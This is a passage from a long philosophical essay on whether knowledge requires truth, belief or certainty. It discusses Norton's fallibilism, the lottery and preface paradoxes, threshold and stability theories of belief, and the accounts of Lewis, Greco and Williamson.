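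Norton is still not a sceptic, because he thinks inferences can be fallible and still be very good. In *Applications of small-e empiricism* (2026) he cites American figures on which a 20-year-old man can expect, on average, to live another 55.63 years, or 20,319 days. If such a man infers every morning that he will survive the day, he will typically be right 20,318 times and wrong once. On Norton's definition, the man knows every morning that he will live through the day, even on the day he dies. JTB's truth condition rules out knowledge on that last morning, but he knows on all the others if his belief is justified each time. JTB doesn't require him to be able to tell that the last morning is different, and he can't.

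Norton also seems to hold truth to a stricter standard than support. He requires absolute assurance before anyone may say that a result is true, but not before anyone may say that it is well supported. Yet people can be wrong about support too. According to Norton's own theory of induction, whether evidence supports a conclusion depends on background facts about the subject. For example, facts about chemical elements allow someone who has measured a few samples of one to infer that all samples melt at the same temperature, but not that they all weigh the same. Those facts are contingent, so by Norton's argument their truth is opaque. He acknowledges in a footnote that scientists who revise their view of the facts must also revise their view of what supported what. If so, the guard at the second library can't be absolutely assured that a work is well justified, just as the guard at the first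 can't be absolutely assured that a work is true. If the second guard admits a work because it is very probably well justified, the first could have admitted works that are very probably true.

The brother's credences show the same thing. On Norton's definition, his sister knows in both of the cases where she has a justified belief in water, so the probability that she knows is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77. That is higher than 0.72, but not meaningfully closer to certainty. Norton's definition also makes it less informative for him to learn that she knows there is water. On JTB, he could then be sure of the water, but on Norton's definition he could only raise his credence from 0.90 to 0.72 / 0.77, or about 0.94, because she might "know" there was water even if the gorge were dry. People often ask someone who knows and then take the answer as settled.

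### Did physicists know that Newton's theory was true?

For more than two centuries physicists had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity. But the theory is not exactly true, since it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. If knowledge is simply well-justified belief, physicists before Einstein seem to have known that gravity works as Newton described. Since whatever supports a theory equally supports the claim that the theory is true, they would also have known that Newton's theory was true, even though it is false.

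Norton accepts the main part of this. In the 2025 draft, Norton points out that what people called scientific knowledge has always included propositions that later turned out to be false, and that we should expect the same of ours. General relativity is our best theory of gravity, but physicists widely expect it to fail at very small scales, where quantum effects matter. The failure of an old theory doesn't show that its supporters were irrational. As Norton puts it in the later book, scientists who make enough inductive gambles will eventually lose one, however carefully they follow the evidence.

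All this is correct about scientists, and a defender of JTB can agree. On JTB, a physicist in 1850 was justified in believing Newton's theory, and he reasonably but mistakenly thought that he knew it. He still knew a great deal. For example, he knew that Newton's equations gave the positions of the planets very accurately, which centuries of observation supported directly and which is still true. Physicists today are in a similar position with general relativity. Few believe that it holds at every scale, so on JTB they don't know that it does. But they believe, on very strong evidence, that it describes the motions of planets very accurately, and if that is true they may well know it.

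Norton could turn to his other proposal and stop using "knowledge" as a technical term. He suggests that we might avoid confusion by speaking only of beliefs that experience supports well. Then he wouldn't have to say that anyone in 1850 knew a falsehood. But he would be claiming that epistemology can manage without a definition of knowledge, rather than offering a better one, and that claim needs a separate argument.

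### Doing without the concept of knowledge

Richard Jeffrey made such a proposal in "Probable Knowledge" in 1968. He denied that the notion of knowledge was as important as philosophers supposed, and wanted to use belief where they had used what he called "the grander concept". With his rule for uncertain evidence, for example, the woman in the dim hallway can revise her opinion about whose scarf she has found, and decide whether to telephone her sister, without first knowing its colour. But the rule doesn't determine whether her glance justified her new credence, so epistemologists would still need an account of justification.

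Mark Kaplan argued in "It's Not What You Know that Counts" (1985) that the concept of knowledge adds nothing to inquiry. Suppose you have looked into a question and come to believe P on good evidence, and you then ask whether you know that P. Kaplan replies that "there is nothing to find out". If you are satisfied that your belief is well founded, you are already satisfied that it meets the other conditions for knowledge, because otherwise you wouldn't think your evidence was good. His argument holds for probabilities in the simplest case. If knowledge is justified true belief, someone who is sure that she has a justified belief in P should have the same credence in "I know that P" as in P, so she learns nothing new by asking whether she knows.

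This is a good point about one's own present beliefs, and it is a problem for Norton, who quotes it with approval, because if there is nothing further to find out, the truth condition doesn't set the inquirer an impossible extra task. Kaplan's point is much weaker when the question is about someone else. The brother may be fairly confident that there is water and still want to find out whether his sister knows it, because she might only be guessing, in which case he should warn her to take a full bottle. It can also be worth asking whether one knew something last year or just happened to be right.

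The philosopher David Papineau thinks the concept of knowledge does harm. In *The disvalue of knowledge* (2019), he calls it "a relic of a bygone age, erroneously supposed to do no harm", adapting Bertrand Russell's joke about causation. His main example is the use of statistical evidence in criminal courts. Suppose that 1,000 people watched a football match, but only 10 paid, and there is no record of who they were. A court tries one of the spectators, picked at random, for getting in without a ticket. The probability that he is guilty is 0.99, but many people would refuse to convict him on that basis, although they would convict on the word of a witness whose identifications are right 95 per cent of the time. One explanation is that the statistics don't let the jury *know* that he is guilty. Papineau argues that a concern with knowledge distorts the use of such evidence and also hampers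 us outside the courts.

The complaint may be fair. A court that rejected the more reliable evidence would, other things being equal, make more mistakes, so it needs a reason to reject it. It may have one. For instance, convicting on statistics alone might give people less reason to obey the law. But the truth condition doesn't cause the problem, and removing it from the definition of knowledge wouldn't solve it. If the spectator really did get in without paying, the jury's belief in his guilt would be both true and highly probable. Someone who denies that the jury knows he is guilty must therefore think that a belief can be true and very probable without being knowledge, presumably because statistics alone can't justify it or because knowledge requires more than JTB.

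In the magazine essay *Knowledge is crude* (2019), Papineau says that the notion of knowledge doesn't pick out anything important. Other philosophers have looked for a use for it. Queloz, in *Our most abstract concepts emerged as solutions to our needs*, observes that a dog who knows where his food is seems to do fine without the concept of knowledge, and asks why people should need it. Fricker (2009), in *The value of knowledge and the test of time*, argues that philosophers miss the most basic value of knowledge when they consider only a single moment. The brother's situation suggests a modest answer to Queloz's question. People depend on one another for information, so they need to pick out whom to believe. A concept that implied only good evidence would serve them less well than one that also implied truth.

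### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Someone may still feel that a person can't know something if she can't tell whether her belief is true. This feeling is close to the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it. The logician Jaakko Hintikka introduced the principle in 1962 in a formal treatment of knowledge. If "Kp" stands for "she knows that p", the principle says that Kp implies KKp, which in turn implies KKKp, and so on without end.

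Norton argues that if knowledge requires truth, the principle fails, because nobody can tell that her belief is true except by having strong evidence for it. The argument doesn't establish this, because on JTB, knowing that one knows takes only a true and justified belief that one knows, and the justification can be fallible at this level too. The visitor to the town square has good evidence that it is noon, which is equally good evidence that his belief about the time is true. If he also has good reason to think his belief justified, and the clocks are working correctly, then he may know that he knows the time. Our inability to tell what is true except through evidence would rule this out only if knowing that one knows required certainty and knowing did not.

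Norton himself offers a better reason for rejecting the principle when he notes that most people believe that the earth goes round the sun but couldn't reconstruct the evidence. If they had to establish that their belief was well supported before they could know this, only astronomers would know it. It is more natural to say that nearly everyone knows it, though few could show that they do.

Probabilities supply another reason. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman believes whatever she has credence above 0.9 in. Based on some rainfall records, she has credence 0.93 that there is water in the gorge. But she isn't quite sure that the records are good enough to justify her belief, and given that there is water, her credence that they are is 0.95. Her credence that she knows there is water should then be 0.93 × 0.95, or about 0.88, which is too low for belief. If there is water and the records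 do justify her belief, JTB implies that she knows there is water. But she doesn't know that she knows it, because she doesn't believe that she knows it. A higher cut-off wouldn't prevent this, since her credence in water could be just above it, and then even a slight doubt about her justification would put her credence that she knows below it.

Her position is not contradictory. Whether there is water depends on the gorge, but whether she knows it also depends on her records and herself. She can be right that there is water, and have good reason to believe it, while still undecided about whether she knows it. Woozley's nervous student is in much the same state during the exam. She gives the right answers because she has learned them, and she finds out that she knew them when she gets her marks.

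## How confident must a believer be?

Ruling out certainty threatens the belief condition of JTB more directly than the truth condition, because whether someone believes a claim depends on her state of mind, while its truth depends on the world. The simplest way to protect the belief condition is to say that someone can believe a claim without having credence 1 in it.

### Belief as high credence

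The threshold view equates belief with credence above some cut-off. Richard Foley, who developed the modern version, wrote that a believer is "sufficiently confident of its truth for our attitude to be one of belief" (quoted in Silva 2024, *The Lockean Thesis*). Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, explain the view with Mark Kaplan's comparison that believing is just having enough confidence, as being a millionaire is just having enough money. Foley also concluded that it is rational to believe a proposition exactly when it is rational to have a high enough credence in it.

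This makes JTB compatible with uncertainty. If a walker has credence 0.995 that there is water in the gorge, her evidence supports that credence, and there is water, then she has a justified true belief even though she isn't certain.

Philosophers agree on little about the cut-off except that it lies between 0.5 and 1. Hájek and Lin note that any exact figure seems arbitrary, but a threshold theorist can reply that "believes" is vague, like "tall", which has no exact minimum height. She can also let the cut-off vary with what is at stake. Moon and Jackson describe someone who has seen her colleague Rachel's coat in the office. If a friend casually asks whether Rachel is in, she says yes, but she would tell police investigating a murder only that she was fairly confident. Dualists, who hold that belief and credence are separate states, say that she relies on her credence when precision matters.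 The threshold theorist can say that her credence is the same both times but that the cut-off is higher when the police ask.

There is also a way to calculate a cut-off. Suppose a true belief has value T, a false belief has a negative value F, and having no belief on the matter has value 0. For someone with credence c in P, the expected value of believing P is cT + (1 − c)F, which is above zero when

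c > −F / (T − F).

If a false belief is 99 times as bad as a true one is good, so that T is 1 and F is −99, the cut-off is 0.99. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) presents a theorem, named after Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst, that a set of beliefs has the greatest expected accuracy exactly when it follows a cut-off of this kind. At the cut-off itself, believing and not believing are both allowed. The theorem assumes that the accuracy of a set is the sum of the values of its members, so a set is no more accurate because its beliefs fit together, and beliefs held with high credence can easily fail to do so.

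### A thousand tickets and a hundred claims

Suppose that to believe something is to have a credence of at least 0.99 in it. A woman knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and that exactly one will win. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. She believes the same of every other ticket. She also believes that some ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

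Henry Kyburg published this paradox in 1961. It becomes a flat contradiction if we add the conjunction rule, which says that anyone who may rationally believe P and may rationally believe Q may also believe "P and Q". By using the rule again and again, the woman could combine her beliefs about the tickets into the belief that every ticket will lose. She would then rationally believe that every ticket will lose and also that one won't. So we have to give up at least one of three claims:

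- High enough credence is sufficient for rational belief.
- The conjunction rule is correct.
- Nobody can rationally believe both a proposition and its negation.

David Makinson's preface paradox (1965) raises the problem without a lottery. Suppose a historian's book makes 100 independent claims, and she has researched each well enough to have credence 0.99 in it. She believes every claim. But her credence that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so on the threshold view she does not believe that the book is free of errors. Two claims are enough to break the conjunction rule, because 0.99 × 0.99 is 0.9801, which is below the cut-off.

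Silva uses a preface case about a person's memories of the past year to argue that rational belief does not *require* high credence. The same reasoning applies to a historian who thinks her book probably contains a mistake. If she may believe each claim in the book, and the conjunction rule is correct, she may also believe all the claims together. Anyone who keeps the rule must therefore either accept that a belief can be rational but improbable or deny that she may believe each claim.

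The historian's position is less awkward than the ticket holder's. All 100 of her claims could be true together, and she does not believe that at least one is false, since her credence in that is only 0.63. If her book made 459 such claims, she would believe that at least one was false.

| | Lottery | 100 claims | 459 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in each belief | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Credence that all of them are true | 0 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
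| Does she believe that at least one is false? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can everything she believes be true? | No | Yes | No |

On the threshold view, the beliefs in the shorter book example break only the conjunction rule. Those in the lottery and longer book examples also break the rule that a rational person's beliefs must be consistent with one another.

### Does the ticket holder know that she has lost?

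Suppose a lottery draw took place last night, and a man who has not heard the result holds a losing ticket. He believes with credence 0.999 that it lost. His belief is true, and his evidence makes it extremely probable. If "justified" means "probable enough", the justified true belief account implies that he knows his ticket lost. Most people would say that he doesn't know until he hears the result, and he would be foolish to throw the ticket away before then.

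A higher cut-off would not help. Suppose a friend phones him from the gorge to say that there is water in it, and he knows her well enough to have credence 0.995 that she is right. If there is water, we would normally say that he knows there is. But he is even more confident that his ticket lost, so any cut-off that excluded the belief about the ticket would also exclude the belief about the water. And no cut-off below 1 could exclude every belief of this kind, because a larger lottery would make him more confident that he had lost. With a million tickets, his credence would be 0.999999.

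Reliabilism, which defines justification by reliability, has the same problem. In *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, Adler (2005) uses a lottery case to argue against the idea that a belief is justified, or is knowledge, when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In this lottery, the habit of believing that one's ticket has lost is right 999 times in 1,000, which makes it more reliable than many people's memory for names.

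The evidence seems to lack a connection to the particular ticket. Silva describes "merely statistical" evidence as evidence that supports a proposition only by making it likely. It does not entail the proposition, the proposition does not explain it, and nobody has perceived or remembered the fact in question. The evidence against Papineau's football spectator was merely statistical. A phone call from the gorge is different because, if the friend is wrong, there must be a special explanation, such as a lie or a visit to another gorge. A winning ticket needs no such explanation, since some ticket had to win. In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant (2020) credit theories based on what is normal with explaining why lottery beliefs differ from ordinary beliefs based on perception or testimony.

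A defender of JTB can deny that the ticket holder's belief is justified, but then a belief must be more than probable to be justified. If his belief is justified, either a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge or he knows that his ticket will lose. But if he knows, then the woman who believed of each of the 1,000 tickets that it would lose also knew, before the draw, of each of the 999 losing tickets that it would lose. That is hard to accept, because she had no idea which ticket would win.

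### Giving up the conjunction rule

Many defenders of the threshold view respond to both paradoxes by rejecting the conjunction rule, and with good reason, because small risks add up. In Silva's example, 12 independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, but their conjunction has a probability of only about 0.28. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021) point out in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs* that the preface paradox counts against the threshold view only for those who also demand belief in the conjunction. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) follow Foley in applying the threshold view to both paradoxes, and use the paradoxes to work out more precisely how belief relates to degrees of confidence.

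Without the conjunction rule, the woman believes of each ticket that it will lose, believes that some ticket will win, and does not believe that every ticket will lose. She never believes both a proposition and its negation, since her credences in the two add up to 1, so they cannot both reach 0.99.

A cut-off below certainty makes deduction less dependable. Gettier's assumption that deduction preserves justification still holds for deductions from a single belief, because whatever P entails is at least as probable as P. But when someone deduces a conclusion from several beliefs, its probability can fall below the cut-off even if every step is valid. A detective who infers the culprit from ten separate facts would have to keep track of how confident she is that all ten are true. This seems right for long chains of uncertain reasoning, but it is odd to demand it of someone who has just combined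 two ordinary beliefs.

Even if we reject the rule, the threshold view still implies that the ticket holder justifiably believes his ticket lost, so JTB still implies that he knows it lost.

### Leitgeb's requirement of stability

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb wants to keep the conjunction rule, consistency and the laws of probability. In his stability theory, a rational believer's credence in what she believes must be high and must stay high whenever she learns something compatible with her beliefs.

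The woman in the lottery fails this test. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. But suppose she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or another ticket that she still considers a possible winner, say ticket 2. Both were equally likely to win, so her credence that ticket 1 will lose would drop to 0.5. She therefore shouldn't believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket, so she should believe only that one of them will win, and the paradox doesn't arise.

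The result depends on which possibilities she distinguishes. If she distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", she cannot represent the news about ticket 2. Her credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose is then stable, and she may believe it.

Goodman and Salow (2023) object in *Belief Revision from Probability* that stability is too much to ask. They test a slightly strengthened version of Leitgeb's theory on a fair coin that someone will flip until it lands heads. It seems reasonable to believe that this will take no more than a million flips. But if the first 999,999 flips all landed tails, the credence that heads would come by the millionth would be only 0.5. The belief is therefore not stable at a cut-off of 0.99, and the same holds for any larger limit on the number of flips. The only informative belief about the number of flips that could be stable is that there will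 be exactly one, but its credence of 0.5 is below the cut-off. The objection is serious, because a reasonable person can believe that a coin will land heads within a million flips and still be ready to change her mind during a very long run of tails.

### Ranking possibilities by how normal they are

Goodman and Salow (2022) begin their own account, in *Epistemology Normalized*, with a man on a cheap bathroom scale that reads 175.4 pounds. He learns that his weight is within some range of that figure, but not exactly what it is. They explain this by comparing how normal different situations are. The bigger the scale's error, the less normal the situation. The man can rule out any situation sufficiently less normal than his actual one. If the scale is badly wrong today, fewer situations meet that condition, so he knows less.

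This leaves "normal" unexplained. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) derive normality from probability. They take a question and rank its possible answers by their probability on a person's evidence. Starting with the most probable answer, they add up the probabilities until the total reaches the cut-off, always including equally probable answers together. The person should believe that the true answer is among those included.

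The question is which flip of the coin will be the first to land heads. The probabilities of the answers are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first six add up to about 0.984 and the first seven to about 0.992, so with a cut-off of 0.99 she believes that heads will come within seven flips. If the first flip lands tails, she stops believing that heads will come by the seventh flip and believes only that it will come by the eighth. Leitgeb's theory doesn't allow her to hold either belief.

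To define knowledge, they measure each answer's typicality, which is the probability that the true answer is no more probable than that one. Heads on the first flip has typicality 1, while heads on the eighth has typicality 1/128, because there is a 1 in 128 chance of getting seven tails first. With a cut-off of 0.99, one possibility is sufficiently less normal than another if its typicality is at most a hundredth of the other's. So if the coin will land heads on the first flip, the woman knows beforehand that getting heads won't take eight flips. If it will take 20, her belief is false and therefore isn't knowledge.

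On this account, what the woman believes and knows about the lottery depends on the question. Relative to "Which ticket will win?", all 1,000 answers are equally probable, so none can be left out, and she neither believes nor knows that any particular ticket will lose. Relative to "Will ticket 1 win?", there are only two answers, and "No" has probability 0.999, so she believes it, and if it is true she knows it. The conjunction rule holds for beliefs relative to one question, but it doesn't let her combine her answers to 1,000 different questions.

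The historian's case works similarly. She believes a claim relative to the question "Is this claim true?" Relative to "Which of my 100 claims are true?", by the calculation, she believes that at most four are false but doesn't believe any particular claim. A modest author might say something similar in a preface.

Goodman and Salow raise a problem for their own account. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets and a million other people hold 1,000 each, and the question is who will win. Alice is the least likely winner, and everyone else's chances add up to far more than 0.99, so the account allows someone to know that Alice will lose, but not that any of the others will. A difference of one ticket shouldn't matter that much. They suggest also requiring a large difference between the probabilities of the two answers being compared. With a cut-off of 0.99, someone could know that Alice will lose only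 if her chance of winning were at most a hundredth of another player's, but it is nearly equal.

Yes-or-no questions cause more trouble. Relative to "Is P true?", a person knows P whenever P is true and probable enough, which is the view that the ticket holder's case seemed to refute. Goodman and Salow mention that one might deny that any conversation supplies such a question, although they also cite arguments that some do. But a ticket holder wants to know "Did my ticket lose?" Excluding yes-or-no questions would also exclude "Is there water in the gorge?", so a philosopher who did so would have to explain the walker's knowledge using another question, perhaps how deep the water is. Goodman and Salow call for further work on how a conversation determines the question. Until someone does that work, their account allows us to avoid saying that the ticket holder knows the ticket lost, but does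 not require us to.

### Knowing something with credence below 0.5

Most epistemologists, however they deal with lotteries, assume that nobody can know something while thinking it less likely than not. Roeber, in *Is Every Theory of Knowledge False?*, argues that the leading theories of knowledge conflict with this assumption. In a case he adapts from Ernest Sosa, Kim tells Tom and Jerry that she has asthma, which is true, and both believe her. Let K be the lowest credence with which anyone can know this, and suppose their evidence supports exactly that credence. Tom's credence is slightly above K, and Jerry's is below K by the same amount. So Tom knows that Kim has asthma and Jerry doesn't.

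The difference is hard to explain with any theory of knowledge. Jerry has the same evidence as Tom and relied on the same source. His belief is just as true, and his credence is no further from what it should be. Roeber considers 15 properties that philosophers have used to explain knowledge, including reliability, intellectual skill and safety from error, and argues that Jerry can do at least as well as Tom on all of them. He adds that the problem doesn't require an exact cut-off, since without one Jerry would still be closer than Tom to lacking knowledge.

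A defender of these theories can answer that a low credence rules out knowledge only because it rules out belief. Roeber calls this principle Dependence. If it is true, Jerry is just closer than Tom to not believing Kim, and the theories need no further condition. But Roeber thinks people can believe things in which they have very low credence. He imagines a man who has credence 0.4 that Kim has asthma and 0.2 in each of three other conditions. The man concludes that she has asthma because it is twice as likely as any of the others. He recommends an inhaler and insists that she has asthma, even while agreeing that she probably doesn't. The man is irrational, but Roeber thinks he clearly believes it. If so, Dependence implies that a credence of 0.4 does not by itself prevent knowledge. Either the leading theories have left something out, or people can know something with credence below 0.5.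 Roeber slightly prefers to revise the theories.

A threshold theorist will say that the man does not believe Kim has asthma and has only picked the most likely diagnosis. This description is possible, but it is awkward to deny that someone has a belief when he sincerely says he has made up his mind.

A better reply is that low credence can prevent knowledge by undermining justification. A defeater is information that would remove a belief's justification if the believer learned it, and many philosophers think a person's own doubts can have the same effect. Someone who thinks Kim probably doesn't have asthma has a strong reason not to believe that she does. Roeber considers a version of this reply, on which Jerry's belief about how probable the asthma is partly undermines his belief that Kim has it. He answers that on many theories a credence is not a belief about probability, so we can suppose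 Jerry has no such belief. But Moon and Jackson defend a "belief-first" view, on which having credence 0.4 in P is the same as believing that P is 0.4 likely. If they are right, we can't suppose that Jerry has the credence without the belief.

Roeber also argues that Tom's overconfidence is as big a mistake as Jerry's underconfidence, and that Jerry could not improve his belief by becoming overconfident instead. But mistakes of the same size can have different effects. A woman who irrationally suspects that her eyes are failing may no longer know what she sees, while a woman who trusts her eyes slightly too much still does. So Jerry can be closer than Tom to losing knowledge even though he has reasoned no worse.

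Roeber's most persuasive case for knowledge with low credence involves a doctor who considers 1,000 possible causes of a patient's strange symptoms. After a brilliant investigation, her credence that the cause is a rare form of asthma is 0.4, and her credence in each of the others is about 0.0006. Asthma is more than 650 times as likely as any other cause, so she correctly concludes that it is the cause. Roeber thinks this looks more like an intellectual achievement than many ordinary examples of knowledge do. Finding the best candidate among a thousand is certainly an achievement, but by the doctor's own figures, there is a 0.6 chance that the patient has something else. She has good reason to begin treating the asthma and equally good reason to keep testing for the other 999 conditions.

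## Does knowledge require certainty after all?

"I know that there is water in the gorge, but there might not be" sounds like a contradiction. Yet fallibilists hold that people can know things on evidence that leaves room for error, and if they are right, the sentence should sound sensible and modest. Some philosophers conclude that knowledge excludes every possibility of error. They must then either show that ordinary people can meet this standard or accept that people know very little.

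Climenhaga, in *A Cumulative Case Argument for Infallibilism*, borrows an argument from Dylan Dodd that knowing P requires P to have probability 1. If someone knows P, then not-P is impossible as far as she is concerned. If not-P is impossible for her, it has probability 0, so P has probability 1. This probability measures how strongly her evidence supports P, not how confident she is. A fallibilist will probably reject the first step, but that step gives a simple explanation of why the remark about the gorge sounds wrong.

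"There is water in the gorge, but there might not be" sounds just as bad, and it doesn't mention knowledge. The trouble may instead come from stating something flatly and then taking it back, since anyone who says she knows that there is water also commits herself to there being water. This doesn't explain an example from David Lewis's *Elusive knowledge* (1996): "He knows, yet he has not eliminated all possibilities of error." Lewis asks contented fallibilists to hear that afresh and admit that it sounds wrong. He thinks fallibilism and scepticism are both mad, and would choose fallibilism if he had to, but he hopes to avoid the choice.

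### Possibilities that we may ignore

On Lewis's definition, someone knows P if and only if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring". "We" are the people discussing her, and she may be one of them. Her evidence eliminates a possibility if her experiences and memories would have been different in it.

Suppose a friend phones a man from the gorge and tells him there is water in it. His evidence eliminates every possibility in which he doesn't seem to hear this news. It doesn't eliminate the possibility that she is lying, that she has gone to the wrong gorge, or that a demon has made him imagine the call. On Lewis's definition, he knows there is water only if we are properly ignoring all of these possibilities.

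Lewis lists rules for which possibilities we may properly ignore. We may never ignore what is actually the case, so if the gorge is dry, the man doesn't know that there is water in it. We also may not ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree, and the degree required is lower when more is at stake. Jurors may normally ignore the possibility that a well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, but not if the victim's worst enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. If we may not ignore one possibility, we may not ignore others that strikingly resemble it. Nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose, because each ticket's winning is much like any other's and one of them will actually win. We may usually ignore failures of perception, memory and testimony, so we may ignore the possibility that the friend is lying, provided she isn't.

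The last rule is that we are not ignoring a possibility if we are paying attention to it. Once somebody mentions the demon, it is no longer true to say that the man knows about the water, although it may be true again when the conversation moves on. This explains why sceptical arguments seem irresistible in a seminar and have no effect outside it. Lewis also accepts the odd result that a person who is good at imagining errors may know less than he would if he were less imaginative. Yet he describes two philosophers who discuss far-fetched errors on a walk in the bush and still know where they are going. He explains this by saying that one compartment of the mind talks philosophy while another navigates, and that a person knows whatever any compartment knows. Spectre (2018), in *Compartmentalized Knowledge*, argues that this repair does more damage than Lewis realized, because either everyday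 knowledge can survive attention to sceptical possibilities, or someone can know a thing despite a relevant possibility that it is false.

A fallibilist can also object that we can be wrong about what to ignore. The man would ignore the possibility of a lie even if his friend were lying. Lewis admits that a person may be unable to tell what is properly ignored, so the man's "infallible" knowledge doesn't make him any surer. If his credence that there is water is 0.995, his credence that he knows it can't be higher.

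Lewis could accept this. He thought that talk of knowledge was a rough but useful approximation for people who aren't clever enough to be perfect Bayesians, and that what matters to a jury is how strongly to believe that the accused is guilty. But he rejected JTB. He thought that a ticket holder has a justified true belief without knowledge, that people know faces without being able to give reasons, and that a timid student can know an answer without believing it.

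### Belief as credence 1

Greco, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, also starts from the possibilities that people ignore, but uses them to explain belief. He means outright belief, which feels from the inside just like knowing, rather than the cautious kind expressed by "yes, I believe so". People can't keep track of every way the world might be, so they treat most questions as settled and think about the few possibilities that remain. On Greco's account, to believe something is to treat it as settled in this way. A person's credences then divide their confidence among the remaining possibilities.

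For example, a woman planning a walk trusts a forecast that gives a 40 per cent chance of rain. She considers two possibilities, a walk in the rain and a walk in dry weather, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6. She takes for granted that the path is open, so it is open in both. Her credence that it is open is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. This is because she isn't considering the possibility of a closed path, not because she has weighed its chance and found it to be zero. Any probability function gives a total of 1 to the set of possibilities it covers. So if her beliefs determine which possibilities are in the set, everything she believes must have credence 1.

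Greco's view that belief requires credence 1 would explain why someone who hasn't heard the result of a lottery can say "There is a 99 per cent chance that my ticket lost" but not "My ticket lost". If people should flatly assert only what they know, and knowledge requires belief, then someone whose credence is below 1 can make only the hedged statement.

The view also explains why beliefs should be consistent. If several propositions are true in every possibility that someone takes seriously, they can all be true together, and their conjunction also has credence 1. A woman who takes seriously that each of 1,000 tickets might win doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, so the lottery paradox doesn't arise. This holds even if some players have more tickets than others, a case that caused trouble for Goodman and Salow's account. The historian with 100 claims in her book is harder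 for the view to handle. While she believes all the claims, she must have credence 1 that the book contains no mistakes, and once she takes seriously the possibility of a mistake, she must stop believing at least one of them.

The view leaves a larger problem for JTB unsolved. A careless man might never consider that his ticket could have won, so he has credence 1 that it lost and throws it away. If his belief is justified and the ticket did lose, JTB still implies that he knew it had lost. To avoid this, we need a way to determine which possibilities he was entitled to ignore, which Greco's account of belief doesn't provide.

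### Changing the stakes

The obvious objection is that a person with credence 1 should accept a bet at any odds, and nobody would do that for ordinary beliefs. Greco looks at his computer and reports without hesitation that it is 9:55, but he would not bet his life on it to win a penny. He answers that the offer changes which possibilities he takes seriously. He had credence 1 that it was 9:55 until the offer made him consider that the clock might be slow, and he then no longer believed outright that it was 9:55. Roger Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) also defended the claims that degrees of belief depend on context and that outright belief is belief to degree 1.

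Greco argues that groups of people behave like this too. In one of his examples, three players tell Scrooge that a die can only land on one of its six faces. Scrooge offers each of them a nickel if it does, but if it balances on an edge, they must give him their savings and half their future earnings. One player points out that it might land on an edge, and another agrees that they should refuse, though they have learned nothing new about dice. Yudkowsky used the same possibility to argue that the six faces should never have a total probability of 1, whereas Greco thinks the players could reasonably ignore it until it mattered.

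He also thinks his view gives a simpler account of learning. In his example, a friend tells him that a party starts at 8, and he conditionalizes on that, so he becomes certain of it. Later he remembers that it is a surprise party, which makes being late worse, and he decides to check the invitation. Someone who wants to avoid certainty could conditionalize only on the friend's having said "8". But high enough stakes could make her doubt even that, so she would probably have to keep credences over a vast range of possibilities and never rule any out. If people need beliefs because they cannot keep track of so many possibilities, it is hard to see how they could do this.

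*Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's version of the appeal to context. One difficulty is that a person's credence can fall from 1 without any change in her evidence. When the players start to consider that the die might land on its edge, they have to give that possibility some credence, but their old credences don't determine how much. One in a million would be more reasonable than one in three, presumably because of what they already knew about dice. So their evidence allowed for the die landing on its edge even while they were certain that it would land on a face. People who are certain in Greco's sense still have grounds for the doubts they set aside.

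A Bayesian might therefore say that an ideal reasoner would never be certain, and that belief is a second-best device for humans. Greco doubts that this ideal makes sense. Such a reasoner would need a complete list of possible theories from the start, because adding one later would mean she had previously left it out, and there may be no such list. For example, nobody in 1850 gave general relativity any credence, because nobody had thought of it.

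### Evidence as knowledge

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson gives certainty a different role. On his view, a person's evidence consists of exactly what she knows. Anything she knows therefore has probability 1 on her evidence, because any proposition has probability 1 given evidence that includes it.

Suppose a ranger tells a walker that there is water in the gorge, and the probability of water given such a report is 0.98. Suppose also that if he is right, she comes to know that there is water by listening to him.

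| | If the ranger is right | If the ranger is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of water, if her evidence is only that he said so | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability of water, if her evidence is everything she knows | 1 | 0.98 |

If he is wrong, she knows only that he said so, and her evidence is weaker than she thinks. She can't tell whether he is wrong, so she can't tell how strong her evidence is.

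Probability 1 in this sense is different from credence 1. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) describes outright belief as a readiness to rely on a proposition when deciding what to do. This readiness comes in degrees and may fall as the stakes rise. There may be no proposition that a person would rely on however high the stakes. The walker can therefore know that there is water, with probability 1 on her evidence, and still be unwilling to stake her house on it.

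Williamson separates belief from credence with two examples. Lottie has a ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets. She has credence 0.9999 that it will lose, and bets accordingly, but she is cautious and forms no belief about whether it will. The ticket wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything, so she can't have believed that it would lose. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. She has credence 1 that it will land tails at least once, but forms no belief about whether it will, and it lands heads every time. If she wasn't mistaken either, even credence 1 is not enough for belief. This counts against Clarke's claim that outright belief simply is belief to degree 1. Greco avoids this objection because he says that belief requires credence 1 but allows that, in infinite cases, someone can have credence 1 without believing.

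A defender of the threshold view could insist that Lottie did have the belief and was wrong. That seems harsh, since she accepted only that her chance of losing was 0.9999, which was true.

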